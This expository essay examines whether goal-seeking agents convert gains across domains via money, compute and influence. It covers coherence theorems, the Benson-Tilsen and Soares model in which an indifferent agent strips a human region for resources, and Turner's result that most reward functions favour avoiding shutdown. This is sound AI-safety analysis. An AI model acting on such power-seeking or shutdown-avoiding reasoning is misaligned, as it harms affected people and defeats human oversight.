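# Money, Compute and Influence as a Common Currency for Goal-Seeking Agents

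## What it means for a resource to be fungible

A resource is fungible when its units are interchangeable and its holder can use them for many different purposes. Money is the standard example. Computing power and influence over other people are useful for almost as many purposes, and an agent can often use one of these three resources to get the others. It can rent processors with money, use processors to do paid work, and use either to help win an audience. This raises the question of whether a capable agent, be it a person, a company or an AI system, will by default use a gain in one area to make progress in another.

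Suppose an AI agent has two jobs. It runs an online bookshop, scored by monthly profit, and translates medical leaflets for a charity, scored by the number of accurate pages. Neither job directly advances the other. But the owner pays for both from one account, which holds $1,000 at the start of the month. The agent draws on it for advertisements, computing time, and occasionally a nurse who checks the medical terms.

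The account links the two jobs. A dollar spent on advertising can't be spent on leaflets. If the advertising brings in $100 more than it cost, the agent can spend that $100 on translation, and at $5 a page the charity gets twenty extra pages. Success in bookselling therefore leads to success in translation, although nobody wrote a rule connecting them. Likewise, a bad month for novels can mean fewer leaflets.

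The bookshop and the translation work are separate *domains*, areas of activity with their own measures of success. A market or a branch of government is also a domain. *Conversion* means using what an agent gained in one domain to obtain something in another. It can be direct, as when the agent gives the nurse free novels in return for an hour of checking, or go through an intermediate resource, as when the agent spends sales revenue on computing time.

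An *optimizer* is an agent that selects the actions it expects to score best by its own objectives. If the agent with the bookshop is an optimizer, it has a reason to move money toward whichever job gains more from the next dollar. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applies the same reasoning within a single machine and calls it the "resource balance principle". If one subsystem would add more expected utility per extra unit of resource than the rest, the machine does better by shifting resources to that subsystem until the marginal contributions are equal. The principle assumes some way of weighing one job against another. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes a chess-playing machine whose designers also want it to play checkers. Before each action, it has to decide which game to play, and therefore how much each game counts.

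None of this requires the agent to like money. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with air travel. People buy plane tickets because they want to get somewhere, and it would be a mistake to assume every passenger has a separate urge to buy tickets.

The owner may object to shifting resources this way. Perhaps the charity contributed $500 of the $1,000 and meant it only for leaflets. The owner could then forbid the agent to spend that $500 on advertisements, or to accept lower accuracy for more profit. Either rule would be an *objective firewall*, a rule or design meant to stop an agent from advancing one objective at the expense of another, or with resources reserved for another.

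The word "fungible" covers two properties, and a resource can have one without the other. In law and economics, it usually means only that one unit is as good as another, so someone who borrows a $100 bill can repay the loan with twenty $5 bills. In the study of politics, it tends to mean that a resource is useful in many different situations. Barrels of the same grade of crude oil are fungible in the first sense but not the second, since they are interchangeable but few landlords would accept them as rent. The reverse is true of a clever person's time, which is useful for nearly anything but differs from anyone else's. Both properties matter in the bookshop case. Dollars are interchangeable, so the balance doesn't show which of them came from the charity, and they have many uses, so the agent can use them for something else.

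### Store, medium and measure

Money has three functions in the shared account. It is a store of means, so the agent can keep June's takings and spend them in September. It is also a medium of exchange. The agent can rent processors with dollars, whereas under barter it would have to find a processor owner who wanted books. Economists call such a match a double coincidence of wants. Finally, money is a measure of value, so the agent can compare an advertisement and a translated page on one scale.

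In *Money and Power*, the political scientist David Baldwin (1971) calculates how much a common measure of value reduces the number of prices an economy needs. In an economy with 500,000 tradable resources and no money, each resource has 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other, for a total of about 125 billion exchange ratios. If people state every price in terms of a single resource, they need only 499,999 prices. This resource need not be the one that changes hands. People can reckon in gold and pay in paper, provided that the paper has a known value in gold.

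Many resources do one of these jobs and fail at the others. Computing time is a poor store of value because nobody can save up a processor's idle hours, and the hardware loses value as better chips arrive. The accuracy score on the leaflets is a measure, but it can't be exchanged for anything. A favor that the nurse owes the agent is a store of a kind, but it is hardly a medium of exchange, because no third party will accept it. So calling influence a "currency" leaves open which of money's jobs it is supposed to do. Resources can still be converted without anything that does all three jobs. The agent that swaps novels for an hour of checking has carried a gain from one domain into another with no common unit, but it had to find the right nurse and guess at a fair rate, and a bargain like that is hard to repeat at scale.

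### Liquidity as a matter of degree

Baldwin judges how close a resource comes to money by its *liquidity*, meaning how many things it can obtain, from how many people, and how quickly. With money, in his words, one can buy "a greater variety of things from more people more quickly". (He calls the range of things "scope" and the range of people "domain", a different use of that word from an area of activity like the bookshop.) Each of these three components varies, so "moneyness" is a matter of degree. Even dollars have limits. An American quarter does not work in a French vending machine, and Baldwin lists atomic bombs, nerve gas and certain kinds of friendship among the things that ordinary buyers cannot get for cash.

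In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin suggested ranking the resources that people use to influence one another by how likely they are to work in most situations, on most people and for most purposes. He expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to rank near the top, and hula hoops and two-headed goats near the bottom. But he thought that no political resource was nearly as fungible as money. The owner of an oil field can exchange it for a factory with little trouble, while a state that owns a nuclear deterrent will struggle to use it to gain leadership of the Third World.

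For a market economy under constitutional government, a rough placement of five resources, from most to least liquid, might look like this:

| Resource | What it can obtain | Who responds to it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Most goods, services and labor on sale | Nearly every seller who takes the currency | Seconds to days |
| Compute | Any work that software can do, or rent from other users | Machines directly; buyers of processor time | At once for work, more slowly for resale |
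| Reputation | Trust, attention, credit, better terms | People who know of it and believe it | Slow to build, fast to use |
| Votes | A share in one body's decisions | Those whom the decisions bind, and people who want the vote cast their way | Only when the body votes |
| Legal authority | The particular acts that an office permits | People within its jurisdiction | At once inside its limits, not at all outside them |

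Compute's fungibility is the least settled of the three, because money is convertible through other people's acceptance of it, while compute is convertible mainly because software can turn it into work that produces goods, income or persuasion. Compute is awkward to trade, since chips differ in speed, memory and location, and credits with one cloud provider are generally worthless at another. But it gains uses as software learns to do more tasks. When only people could translate medical leaflets, the agent needed money to get them translated; now processor time may be enough. Compute may even be more useful to hold than money in some cases, since a government or company that restricts access to its processors can refuse a buyer who has plenty of cash.

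Reputation also differs from money. The bookshop's high customer rating does not shrink when the agent relies on it, as a bank balance would, but the agent cannot transfer half of it to the translation project. It can still convert the rating in steps, because the rating attracts customers, who bring in revenue that the agent can spend on leaflets. Agents often convert illiquid gains this way. A resource that gets an agent only one thing is still convertible if that thing is money or can be sold for money.

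Votes and legal authority rank low in liquidity because each works only where rules give it effect. A police officer's authority, for example, covers a short list of acts in one jurisdiction. But authority can be broader. Baldwin points to totalitarian states, where membership of the ruling party can give a person power over others at home, at social events, in shops and on the street. He suspects that the narrowness of official authority elsewhere is an important safeguard of limited government, and he doubts that anyone should want a political equivalent of money. A resource's liquidity therefore depends on the setting, as with woodpecker scalps, which have been money in some places but had no buyers in others.

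### Power and the resources behind it

*Power* is the ability to bring about a range of outcomes, including by changing what others do. The five resources in the table are what an agent uses to exercise power. Money is easy to confuse with power because people who can afford something can usually get it. Baldwin separates the two by treating purchasing power as a relation between a buyer and a seller. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, would have had no purchasing power however much gold he owned. Even with other people around, money is neither sufficient nor necessary to get them to sell. An honest face, a good reputation or knowing the seller sometimes works almost as well.

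Both facts could affect the bookshop agent. If an advertising network refuses accounts run by machines, the agent can't advertise there even with $1,000. The nurse may check the leaflets for free if she believes in the charity's work.

Whether something counts as a resource depends on who is trying to get whom to do what. Baldwin observes that neither oil nor uranium was a power resource before the nineteenth century, because nobody had a use for them. He thinks many puzzles about strong states that fail to get their way come from overlooking this. Such a state often "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", meaning that its resources were suited to a different task, though people tend to say it used them badly.

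Baldwin uses "power" more narrowly than the definition above, only for effects on other people's behavior. Under the wider definition, a castaway who picks apples from a tree also has power, because he can change the world even without anyone's cooperation. The wider definition suits AI systems better, because an agent with a large supply of compute can write, calculate, search and build software by itself, and may accomplish a lot before it has to persuade or pay anyone. Under either definition, counting an agent's resources gives evidence about its power but does not measure it.

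### Where the question comes from

The idea that one kind of power can turn into another is older than computers. Bertrand Russell (1938), in *Power*, compared power to energy, which continually changes from one form to another. Wealth can come from military strength or influence over opinion, and it can also produce them, so Russell denied that any one form was the source of the rest and thought social science should look for the laws of these transformations. In the 1960s the sociologist Talcott Parsons and the political scientist Karl Deutsch used money as the model instead. Deutsch called power the currency of politics, and Parsons (1963), in *The Concept of Influence*, treated influence as a generalized medium of persuasion analogous to money. In artificial intelligence, Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems would show certain drives whatever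 their designers had built them for, including a drive to acquire resources. Omohundro later gave the example of a chess robot, which would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name *instrumental convergence* to the general claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Arbital adds that this holds by default and for most goals, so an agent deliberately built as an exception does not refute it.

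There are three main positions on whether gains in one domain will convert into gains in another. The first is that an optimizer with a shared budget will convert by default, because a limit on the budget gives each use of it a *shadow price*, the amount by which the overall score would rise if the limit were one unit looser. Opponents reply, as Baldwin did to Parsons and Deutsch, that power depends too much on particular people, tasks and settings to work like money. The third position is that builders can block conversion, for instance with separate budgets or with a *lexicographic ordering*, a ranking of objectives in which no gain on a lower one can make up for any loss on a higher one. The first and third positions are compatible, and people who expect conversion by default may have the strongest reason to hope that builders can block it.

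## The case for conversion: one budget puts a price on every objective

An optimizer can have reason to move money between objectives even if it doesn't care about money. The best-known illustration is a hospital administrator called Robert. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) borrowed Robert from a psychology experiment of 2000. Subjects read that Robert could spend $1,000,000 of his hospital's money on a liver transplant for Johnny, who was five, or on other needs such as better equipment. Most of them got angry at Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky points out that better equipment presumably saves lives too.

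### One price per life

In Yudkowsky's version, Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible, counting every life equally. He has a long list of options, which includes these three:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nurses in hygiene when they insert central lines | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |
| A new dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
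| A liver for Johnny | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose Robert pays for the liver and turns down the dialysis machine. He could cancel the transplant, buy the machine and save three people instead of one, with $900,000 left over. More generally, if he funds one option and rejects another that costs less per life, he can save more lives by moving money from the first to the second. Once he has made every such swap, everything he funds costs less per life than everything he rejects. Some figure, say $500,000 per life, must then separate what he funds from what he rejects, and an observer could predict his choices from that figure alone. If no single figure fits his choices, he could have saved more people with the same money.

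The swaps are possible because Robert can use any dollar for any option. Each dollar he spends could have saved lives elsewhere, and in Yudkowsky's words "this opportunity cost is the same for every dollar because money is fungible". If $1 million of the budget were a grant restricted to liver transplants, those dollars would have a different opportunity cost, and canceling Johnny's transplant would free no money for dialysis.

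The legal scholar Govind Persad makes the same argument about actual transplants. Many other lifesaving treatments are more cost-effective and compete for the same limited budget, so paying for transplants can use up money that would have saved more people. Advocates of procuring more organs tend to assume instead that more transplants mean more lives saved.

### From one objective to several

Yudkowsky imagines that Robert values the life of one ten-year-old as much as the lives of five seventy-year-olds. Robert would then shift $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children, although this saves six fewer lives. He is no longer trying to save as many lives as possible, so we need a different test for waste.

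Yudkowsky finds one by switching to fruit. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, and makes three trades:

| Trade | Apples afterwards | Oranges afterwards | Apples per orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Alice ends up with three fewer apples and no more oranges than she started with. As long as she likes apples, she would have done better by making no trades, whatever she thinks an orange is worth. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for two or three, and no single exchange rate makes all three trades sensible.

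The same thing can happen to Robert. If he gives up eight old people to save two children in one department, and then gives up two children to save five old people in two others, he has lost three old people without saving any more children. To avoid such losses, he has to act as if a child were worth the same number of old people everywhere in the hospital. The argument doesn't determine that number, which could be five, one or a half.

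The general condition for dividing a budget is standard in economics. Suppose an agent has a budget B, spends x on one objective and spends the rest, B − x, on another. The spending produces f(x) units of the first and g(B − x) units of the second, with diminishing returns, so that each further dollar adds less than the one before. If the agent gives weight a to a unit of the first objective and weight b to a unit of the second, it wants to make a·f(x) + b·g(B − x) as large as possible. Provided that it spends something on both, the best split satisfies

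a·f′(x) = b·g′(B − x) = λ

where f′ and g′ are the gains from the last dollar spent on each objective. If the weighted gain were higher for the first objective, the agent could improve its total by moving a dollar there. Diminishing returns narrow the difference with each dollar moved, and the agent stops when the two sides are equal. Their common value, λ, is the shadow price of the budget. Omohundro's resource balance principle applies the same condition to the parts of a machine.

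Suppose $x million spent on the children's ward saves 40√x children, $y million spent on the geriatric ward saves 150√y old people, and Robert counts a child as five old people. If he splits his $100 million evenly, he saves about 283 children and 1,061 old people. But the last million in the children's ward saves about 2.8 children, which he counts as 14 old people, while the last million in the geriatric ward saves fewer than 11. So he moves money to the children's ward until it has $64 million and the geriatric ward has $36 million. He now saves 320 children and 900 old people, and the last million would save either 2.5 children or 12.5 old people, which is the same five-to-one ratio as his weights.

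At this point, saving another child costs $400,000 and saving another old person costs $80,000. These costs set an exchange rate between the wards, so $400,000 freed in either ward can save one more child or five more old people. Suppose the children's ward earns $10 million by renting out a scanner. Robert does the most good by dividing the new total of $110 million in the same proportions, which sends $3.6 million of the earnings to the geriatric ward. The hospital then saves about 16 more children and 44 more old people. The geriatric ward benefits from the children's ward's earnings only because Robert still spends each dollar where it does the most good.

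A single split can't reveal inconsistency. An observer who saw only the even split would conclude that Robert counts a child as 3.75 old people, which is a consistent view. Waste shows up only when an agent trades the same objectives against each other at different rates in different places, as Alice did.

### What the argument assumes

The argument requires the objectives to share a budget. Without a shared budget, money can stay where it saves fewer years of life. In the 1990s, according to NCPA, a US think tank, the US spent about $253 million a year on heart transplants, at $158,000 for each year of life saved. It also spent $2.8 million a year on controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, at $5.4 million for each year of life. At the transplant rate, the phosphorus money would have bought about 18 years of life annually instead of roughly half a year. But nobody in Robert's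 position controlled both sums and could move money between them. Reserving part of a single budget has a similar effect, because the reserved part gets its own shadow price.

Options also have to be divisible, or at least small relative to the budget. Yudkowsky notes that Robert can't buy an option that costs $200 million, even if it would save 100,000 lives at $2,000 each. Large options can also break the rule of one price even when he can afford any one of them. Suppose Robert has $10 million left and can choose from one option that saves 13 lives for $6 million and two that each save 10 lives for $5 million. He saves the most lives by taking both $5 million options, which means paying $500,000 per life while refusing an option that costs about $462,000 per life.

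Operations researchers worked out when a single price can identify the best plan in such cases. They set a price for the resource and find the plan with the highest score after subtracting the cost of what it uses. If that plan uses exactly the budget, no other plan within the budget can beat it. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that this works even without smooth curves, but that sometimes no price leads to a solution. For all-or-nothing projects, *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* (1968) showed that the method finds only some of the optimal plans. Still, an agent that funds options in order of cost per life, starting with the lowest, until one doesn't fit falls short of the best plan by at most the lives that option would have saved, which is a small loss when each option is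 small.

Finally, the agent must waste nothing, which is a demanding condition. Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* reports expert estimates that the best charities save about 100 times as many lives per dollar as typical ones. Donors could move money from typical charities to the best ones within the same budget, but many don't. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but expects a much more capable machine to look consistent to people, who couldn't spot its mistakes.

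Robert doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he accepts every option under $500,000 per life and rejects every option over $600,000, with none in between, then any price between those figures describes his behavior equally well. He may refuse to think about a figure and just rearrange his choices until he can't see how to save anyone else. A price on every objective also doesn't mean that an agent will do anything for money. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) observes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with such objectives has to count its losses on them before it converts anything.

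### The dispute over coherence theorems

Yudkowsky presents the hospital and fruit examples as simple cases of *coherence theorems*. The general idea is that an agent that never throws away things it wants must behave as if it had a consistent utility function, which gives outcomes numerical scores. He concedes in a footnote that nothing he presents is a proof.

The most famous result associated with this idea is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states it for an agent that ranks lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. If the ranking meets four conditions, the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. *Completeness* means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. *Transitivity* means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. *Continuity* rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities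 change slightly. *Independence* means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't affect which of the two the agent prefers.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that neither this theorem nor any related one supports Yudkowsky's claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume the four conditions, and their theorem doesn't concern waste. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument, does concern waste, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

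Thornley's main target is completeness. A woman might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has a *preferential gap*, and there is no exchange rate between the egg and the album. The usual argument against such gaps is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards. The woman swaps the egg and a dollar for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, and has lost a dollar. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defends all four conditions with arguments of this type. Thornley replies that nothing in her preferences forces her to make the second swap. She can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down, and this never requires her to act against a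 preference. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves that agents with gaps can protect themselves from every money pump in which their preferences would compel them to take part.

Independence has its critics too. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that an agent can safely violate it by choosing the best overall plan at the start and sticking to it. This is less of a threat to the case for conversion, because such an agent still ranks all its options and has a reason to move money toward the better one, although what it will pay for a gamble depends on what else it holds.

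Incompleteness matters more, but it doesn't affect the original hospital case. If Robert cares only about the number of lives saved, that number ranks every plan, and his preferences have no gaps. Gaps can arise when he has several objectives. Suppose he would let one child die to save ten old people but not to save two, and has no view about the numbers in between. With an even split of the $100 million, the last million could save 3.75 old people for every child. That rate falls inside the gap, so he has no reason to move money to either ward. When the scanner earns $10 million, he can leave it all with the children, because the rate rises only to about 4.1. An agent with gaps may convert, but its preferences don't require it to. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, hopes to use gaps of this kind to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown.

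Wentworth and Lorell (2024) replied to the critics with a small proof in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. An agent moves step by step through a world without chance, and only the final state has any value. Suppose the agent can reach every state from every other, but always stays where it is. This policy is optimal from every starting state only if each state is at least as good as all the others, which means they are all equally good. In general, if an agent's choices are inconsistent enough to link every final state in this way, they are optimal only if the agent values all those states equally. The proof uses no trades, adversaries or money pumps, which answers the complaint that nobody will bother to exploit a real agent.

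It doesn't answer Thornley, though. An agent with a preferential gap between every pair of states could also stay where it is without giving up anything it prefers. Wentworth and Lorell respond that coherence is about the preferences an agent reveals by its choices, regardless of what else goes on inside it. That is reasonable, but their theorem then describes agents that do steer toward particular outcomes, and the question is whether AI systems will be like that. Their result also leaves out uncertainty, and they say the proof would fail if the agent were uncertain about its current state.

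Levine gives two reasons to expect agents that behave like utility maximizers. Competition may eliminate agents that others can exploit, and reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, scores their actions with a single number. He adds that a trained agent often doesn't adopt that score as its own goal. The way developers collect human preferences may also make gaps in an agent's preferences less likely. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes this process because people who supply the data always have to pick one of the alternatives and can't call them incomparable. The paper would abandon completeness for agents with several competing utilities.

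AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* takes a position between the two camps, arguing that agents with preferences have an incentive to become more coherent, though this incentive may often be too weak to matter. That seems about right for agents in general. The incentive should be strongest when an agent has one budget and one score, and a business is likely to set up an agent meant to make money that way.

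### Recognizing a resource

Wentworth defends coherence arguments but raises a different problem. Suppose someone pays $1 to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, $1 to swap mushroom for anchovy, and $1 to swap anchovy back to pepperoni. This looks like a waste of $3 only if the person would rather have more money, other things being equal. Wentworth calls money a "measuring stick of utility". More of it is better, and amounts add up, so an observer can use it to work out what the agent wants. Without a measuring stick, the observer could just as well say that the person spent the $3 because they enjoy swapping pizzas.

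But the observer needs some way to know what to use as a measuring stick. Wentworth imagines receiving a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics and having to write a program that finds all the resources in it. The program can't look for whatever the agents gather and spend, because it would first have to identify the agents. The case for conversion could become circular in the same way. If we define a resource as whatever optimizers collect and exchange, then the claim that optimizers collect and exchange resources is trivially true.

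Wentworth answers that money and energy are useful for so many different goals that almost any effective agent would avoid throwing them away. He admits that this is an intuition and not yet a mathematical argument. It also relies on instrumental convergence, which is part of what the case for conversion is meant to establish.

The toy theorem avoids the problem by leaving out money and judging the agent by the final state. In a later online exchange, *What do people mean when they say that something will become more...* (2025), the questioner objected that anyone can redescribe "losing resources" as spending them to satisfy a preference. The respondent cited the toy theorem and agreed that it restricts the agent to goals about some future state of the world. This rules out the person who simply enjoys changing pizzas, but the observer must then know which features of the future count. Another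 participant warned that observers easily get this wrong. For example, restaurants repeatedly sell people food, and nobody thinks they are money-pumping their customers.

Most of this difficulty disappears for an agent like the one that runs the bookshop. The owner wrote the scores and can read the account, so she knows what the agent is trying to do and what it spends. She will have more trouble tracking resources that never appear in an account, such as goodwill with the nurse or a following among customers. The agent might build up either one and later use it for a purpose that nobody expected.

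## The case for conversion: why agents gather resources in domains they do not value

Robert cared about both of his wards, so he had a reason to spend money on either. An agent can also have a reason to work in a domain it doesn't care about. Suppose the bookshop's owner stops scoring the agent on profit and scores it only on accurate leaflets. If the agent is an optimizer, it will keep selling books as long as the shop makes a profit, because the profit pays for translation. But it no longer has any reason to look after the shop for its own sake, so it will sell the stock and the customer list if that would pay for more pages than running the business.

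The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an extreme case in which a machine turns the whole Earth into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis. The arguments behind such stories were informal for years, but since 2016 several researchers have tried to state them as theorems, which makes their assumptions easier to see.

### Separate regions and a common pool

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes an agent that acts in a universe divided into regions. For the agent with two jobs, the bookshop could be one region and the translation work another. At each time step, the agent takes one action in every region. What happens in a region depends only on its current state and the agent's action there, so nothing the agent does in the bookshop directly changes the translation work.

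The agent's utility also splits up by region. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the final states of the regions, then

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Because the agent's utility is the sum of these terms, the state of one region never affects how much the agent values the state of another. An agent is *indifferent* to a region if every final state of that region has the same utility.

The regions are linked only by a shared pool of resources. At each step the agent divides as much of the pool as it likes among the regions, and what it allocates to a region determines which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. Any remaining or new resources go back into the pool, and the agent can allocate them to any region at the next step. The agent knows all the rules and picks the feasible plan with the highest final utility.

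Resources in this model needn't be physical. Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat a technology as a resource that lets an agent take a new action, replacing some resources with others. For example, an agent with a printing press in its pool could turn paper and ink into books. The rules of the universe fix the terms of every conversion, so the agent never has to find a buyer or agree on a price.

The theorems rely on the idea of a *cheap lunch*, a course of action in one region that never uses up the resources allocated to it and at some point produces new ones. If it needs no resources to begin with, it is a *free lunch*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind activities such as making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy but later returns more. Their formal definition is stricter than this example, since it requires every step to preserve the resources that went into it, and making solar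 panels uses up energy before the panels return any.

The first theorem makes a modest claim about regions to which the agent is indifferent. If such a region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources some optimal plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan takes the lunch, because extra resources do no harm.

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the agent must take resources from a region it is indifferent to. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without resources from this one. Suppose a cheap lunch here would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that scores more than u, and that the lunch doesn't tie up anything the plan needs. Then every optimal plan takes resources from this region. This is because a plan that takes nothing from the region can score at most u elsewhere, and the region itself adds the same amount to the total whatever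 happens to it, so the plan that takes the lunch has a higher total.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Let Δu be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst final states. If the plan elsewhere scores more than u + Δu, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region. Mild concern therefore doesn't protect a region whose resources are worth more to the agent elsewhere.

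These two theorems guarantee only that the agent does something productive in the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world called the Bit Universe to show how an agent could take all of a region's resources.

### The Bit Universe

Each region in the Bit Universe is a row of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which produces one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1, or the reverse. At each time step it can burn one bit and flip one bit in every region. It wants as many ones as possible, and gives each region a weight for how much its ones count.

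Suppose there are three regions of four bits each. Region h has weight 0, and the agent hasn't burned any of the bits in region h. The other two regions each have weight 1 and together hold four ones and four zeros. The agent starts with no energy.

Burning bits in h gives the agent energy without destroying anything it values. In the first step, the agent burns one of h's bits and gains a unit of energy. In the second, it spends that unit to flip a zero in another region and burns another bit in h. After five steps, h consists of four X's (burned bits) and the other regions have eight ones. This is the best possible result because the agent values only those eight bits.

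If the agent cannot use h, it must get its energy from the regions it cares about. Burning a one to flip a zero gains nothing, because the agent loses a one for each one it makes. Burning a zero is better, but that zero can then never become a one. With four zeros, the agent does best by burning two and flipping the other two, for a total of six ones.

| Plan | Bits burned in h | Zeros burned elsewhere | Zeros flipped | Final ones that count |
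|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Leave h alone | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Burn half of h | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Burn all of h | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

If the agent leaves h alone, it ends up with six ones instead of eight, because it has to use as fuel two zeros that it could otherwise have turned into ones. Since h holds four units of energy, each unit is worth half a one on average, which is about the shadow price of energy. The agent would therefore give up some ones for access to h, even though it is indifferent to h itself.

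We can use the same numbers to work out how much the agent must care about h to leave it alone. Suppose h's four bits are all ones and the agent gives each of them a weight w. It scores 6 + 4w if it leaves them alone and 8 if it burns them all. With w = 0.4, it burns them, because leaving them alone would score only 7.6, but with w = 0.6, it leaves them alone and scores 8.4. The threshold is w = 0.5, as Theorem 3 implies, because the most the agent can lose in h is 4w and the gain elsewhere is 2.

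Even a weight of 0.6 protects h only because h's bits already have the value the agent prefers. If the bits were zeros, the agent would burn all four and use the energy to make ones elsewhere, where they count for more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show more generally that an agent with a positive weight on h leaves at most one of its bits at 0, and burns the rest or sets them to 1. They compare h to the part of the universe where people live. People have complicated preferences about that region, and what the agent would make of it is unlikely to match them.

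Benson-Tilsen and Soares dispute the view that powerful machines would leave people alone because resources are so plentiful elsewhere. Even if the asteroid belt is a better place for solar panels, an agent could use both the asteroid belt and the Earth. It would leave the Earth's resources alone only if taking them used up more than it gained. They doubt that it would, since each square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and on average carries another 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. They also dispute the view that machines would prefer trade. An agent in their model trades only when trade brings it more than force or other means would, so trade is a reliable protection only against an agent that isn't much more powerful than its partners.

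The reply about abundance depends on the agent always having a use for more. If the other regions of the Bit Universe already held eight ones, burning h would achieve nothing, and Theorem 2 wouldn't apply. In this model, an agent that can fully satisfy its goal elsewhere has no reason to touch a region it doesn't value.

### Keeping options open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built resources into their model. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked what most goals have in common in a model without them. They used *Markov decision processes*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which consist of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A *reward function* gives every state a number, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible over time, though later rewards may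 count for less.

An agent at a fork can go left to state A, or go right and choose between states B and C. It can't turn back, it stays in the state it reaches, and it cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. A has the highest reward in two of them, so going left is optimal in two cases and going right is optimal in four.

The reason is a symmetry. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns any assignment in which A is best into one in which B is best, so the agent should go right instead of left. No two assignments that favor left turn into the same assignment, so at least as many must favor right. More do, because C can also be best. For any starting rewards, not only 1, 2 and 3, left is optimal in no more of their rearrangements than right is.

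Turner and colleagues proved this for much larger environments. Suppose the paths open to the agent after going right include a copy of all the paths open after going left, with the states relabeled, and the agent can't reach either side by another route. Then going right is optimal for most reward functions, meaning that among the rearrangements of any reward function, going right is optimal in at least as many as going left. A similar result holds under weaker conditions for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. These agents tend to end up where they have more states, or cycles of states, to settle into.

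They define the *power* of a state as the average reward an optimal agent could get from there, across many reward functions. This is close to the wide definition of power as the ability to bring about a range of outcomes. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

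An agent that is shut down typically can't reach any other state, so most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, and the screen never changes after that. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of other final situations. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

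The argument that agents will try to stay alive applies less securely to gathering money. Money gives an agent more options, but an agent with $1,000 may have spent a month earning it, and other people may have reacted, so it may not have all the options it would have had without the money. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents who care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

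They also show that seeking power can be a detour. In one small environment with random rewards, an agent can choose between a state with a power of 3/4 and a state with a power of 2/3, but choosing the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Similarly, a translator who already has everything she needs for today's leaflet would only delay it by earning more money first.

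Real agents are rarely optimal, but the theorem assumes optimality. A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), replaces that assumption with a weaker condition. For example, a procedure might take a number from 1 to 6 and select outcome A if the number is 1 and outcome B otherwise. It optimizes nothing, but five of its six settings lead to B. The condition is that changing the setting can redirect the agent from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one, and most settings then lead to the larger set. A procedure that selects A at every setting has no such tendency.

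All of these results count possible goals or settings, but developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad objects that facts about rearranged goals are of little use in predicting how an agent will behave with its actual goals. The theorems become less useful as we learn more about an agent's goals.

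### Vouchers and cash

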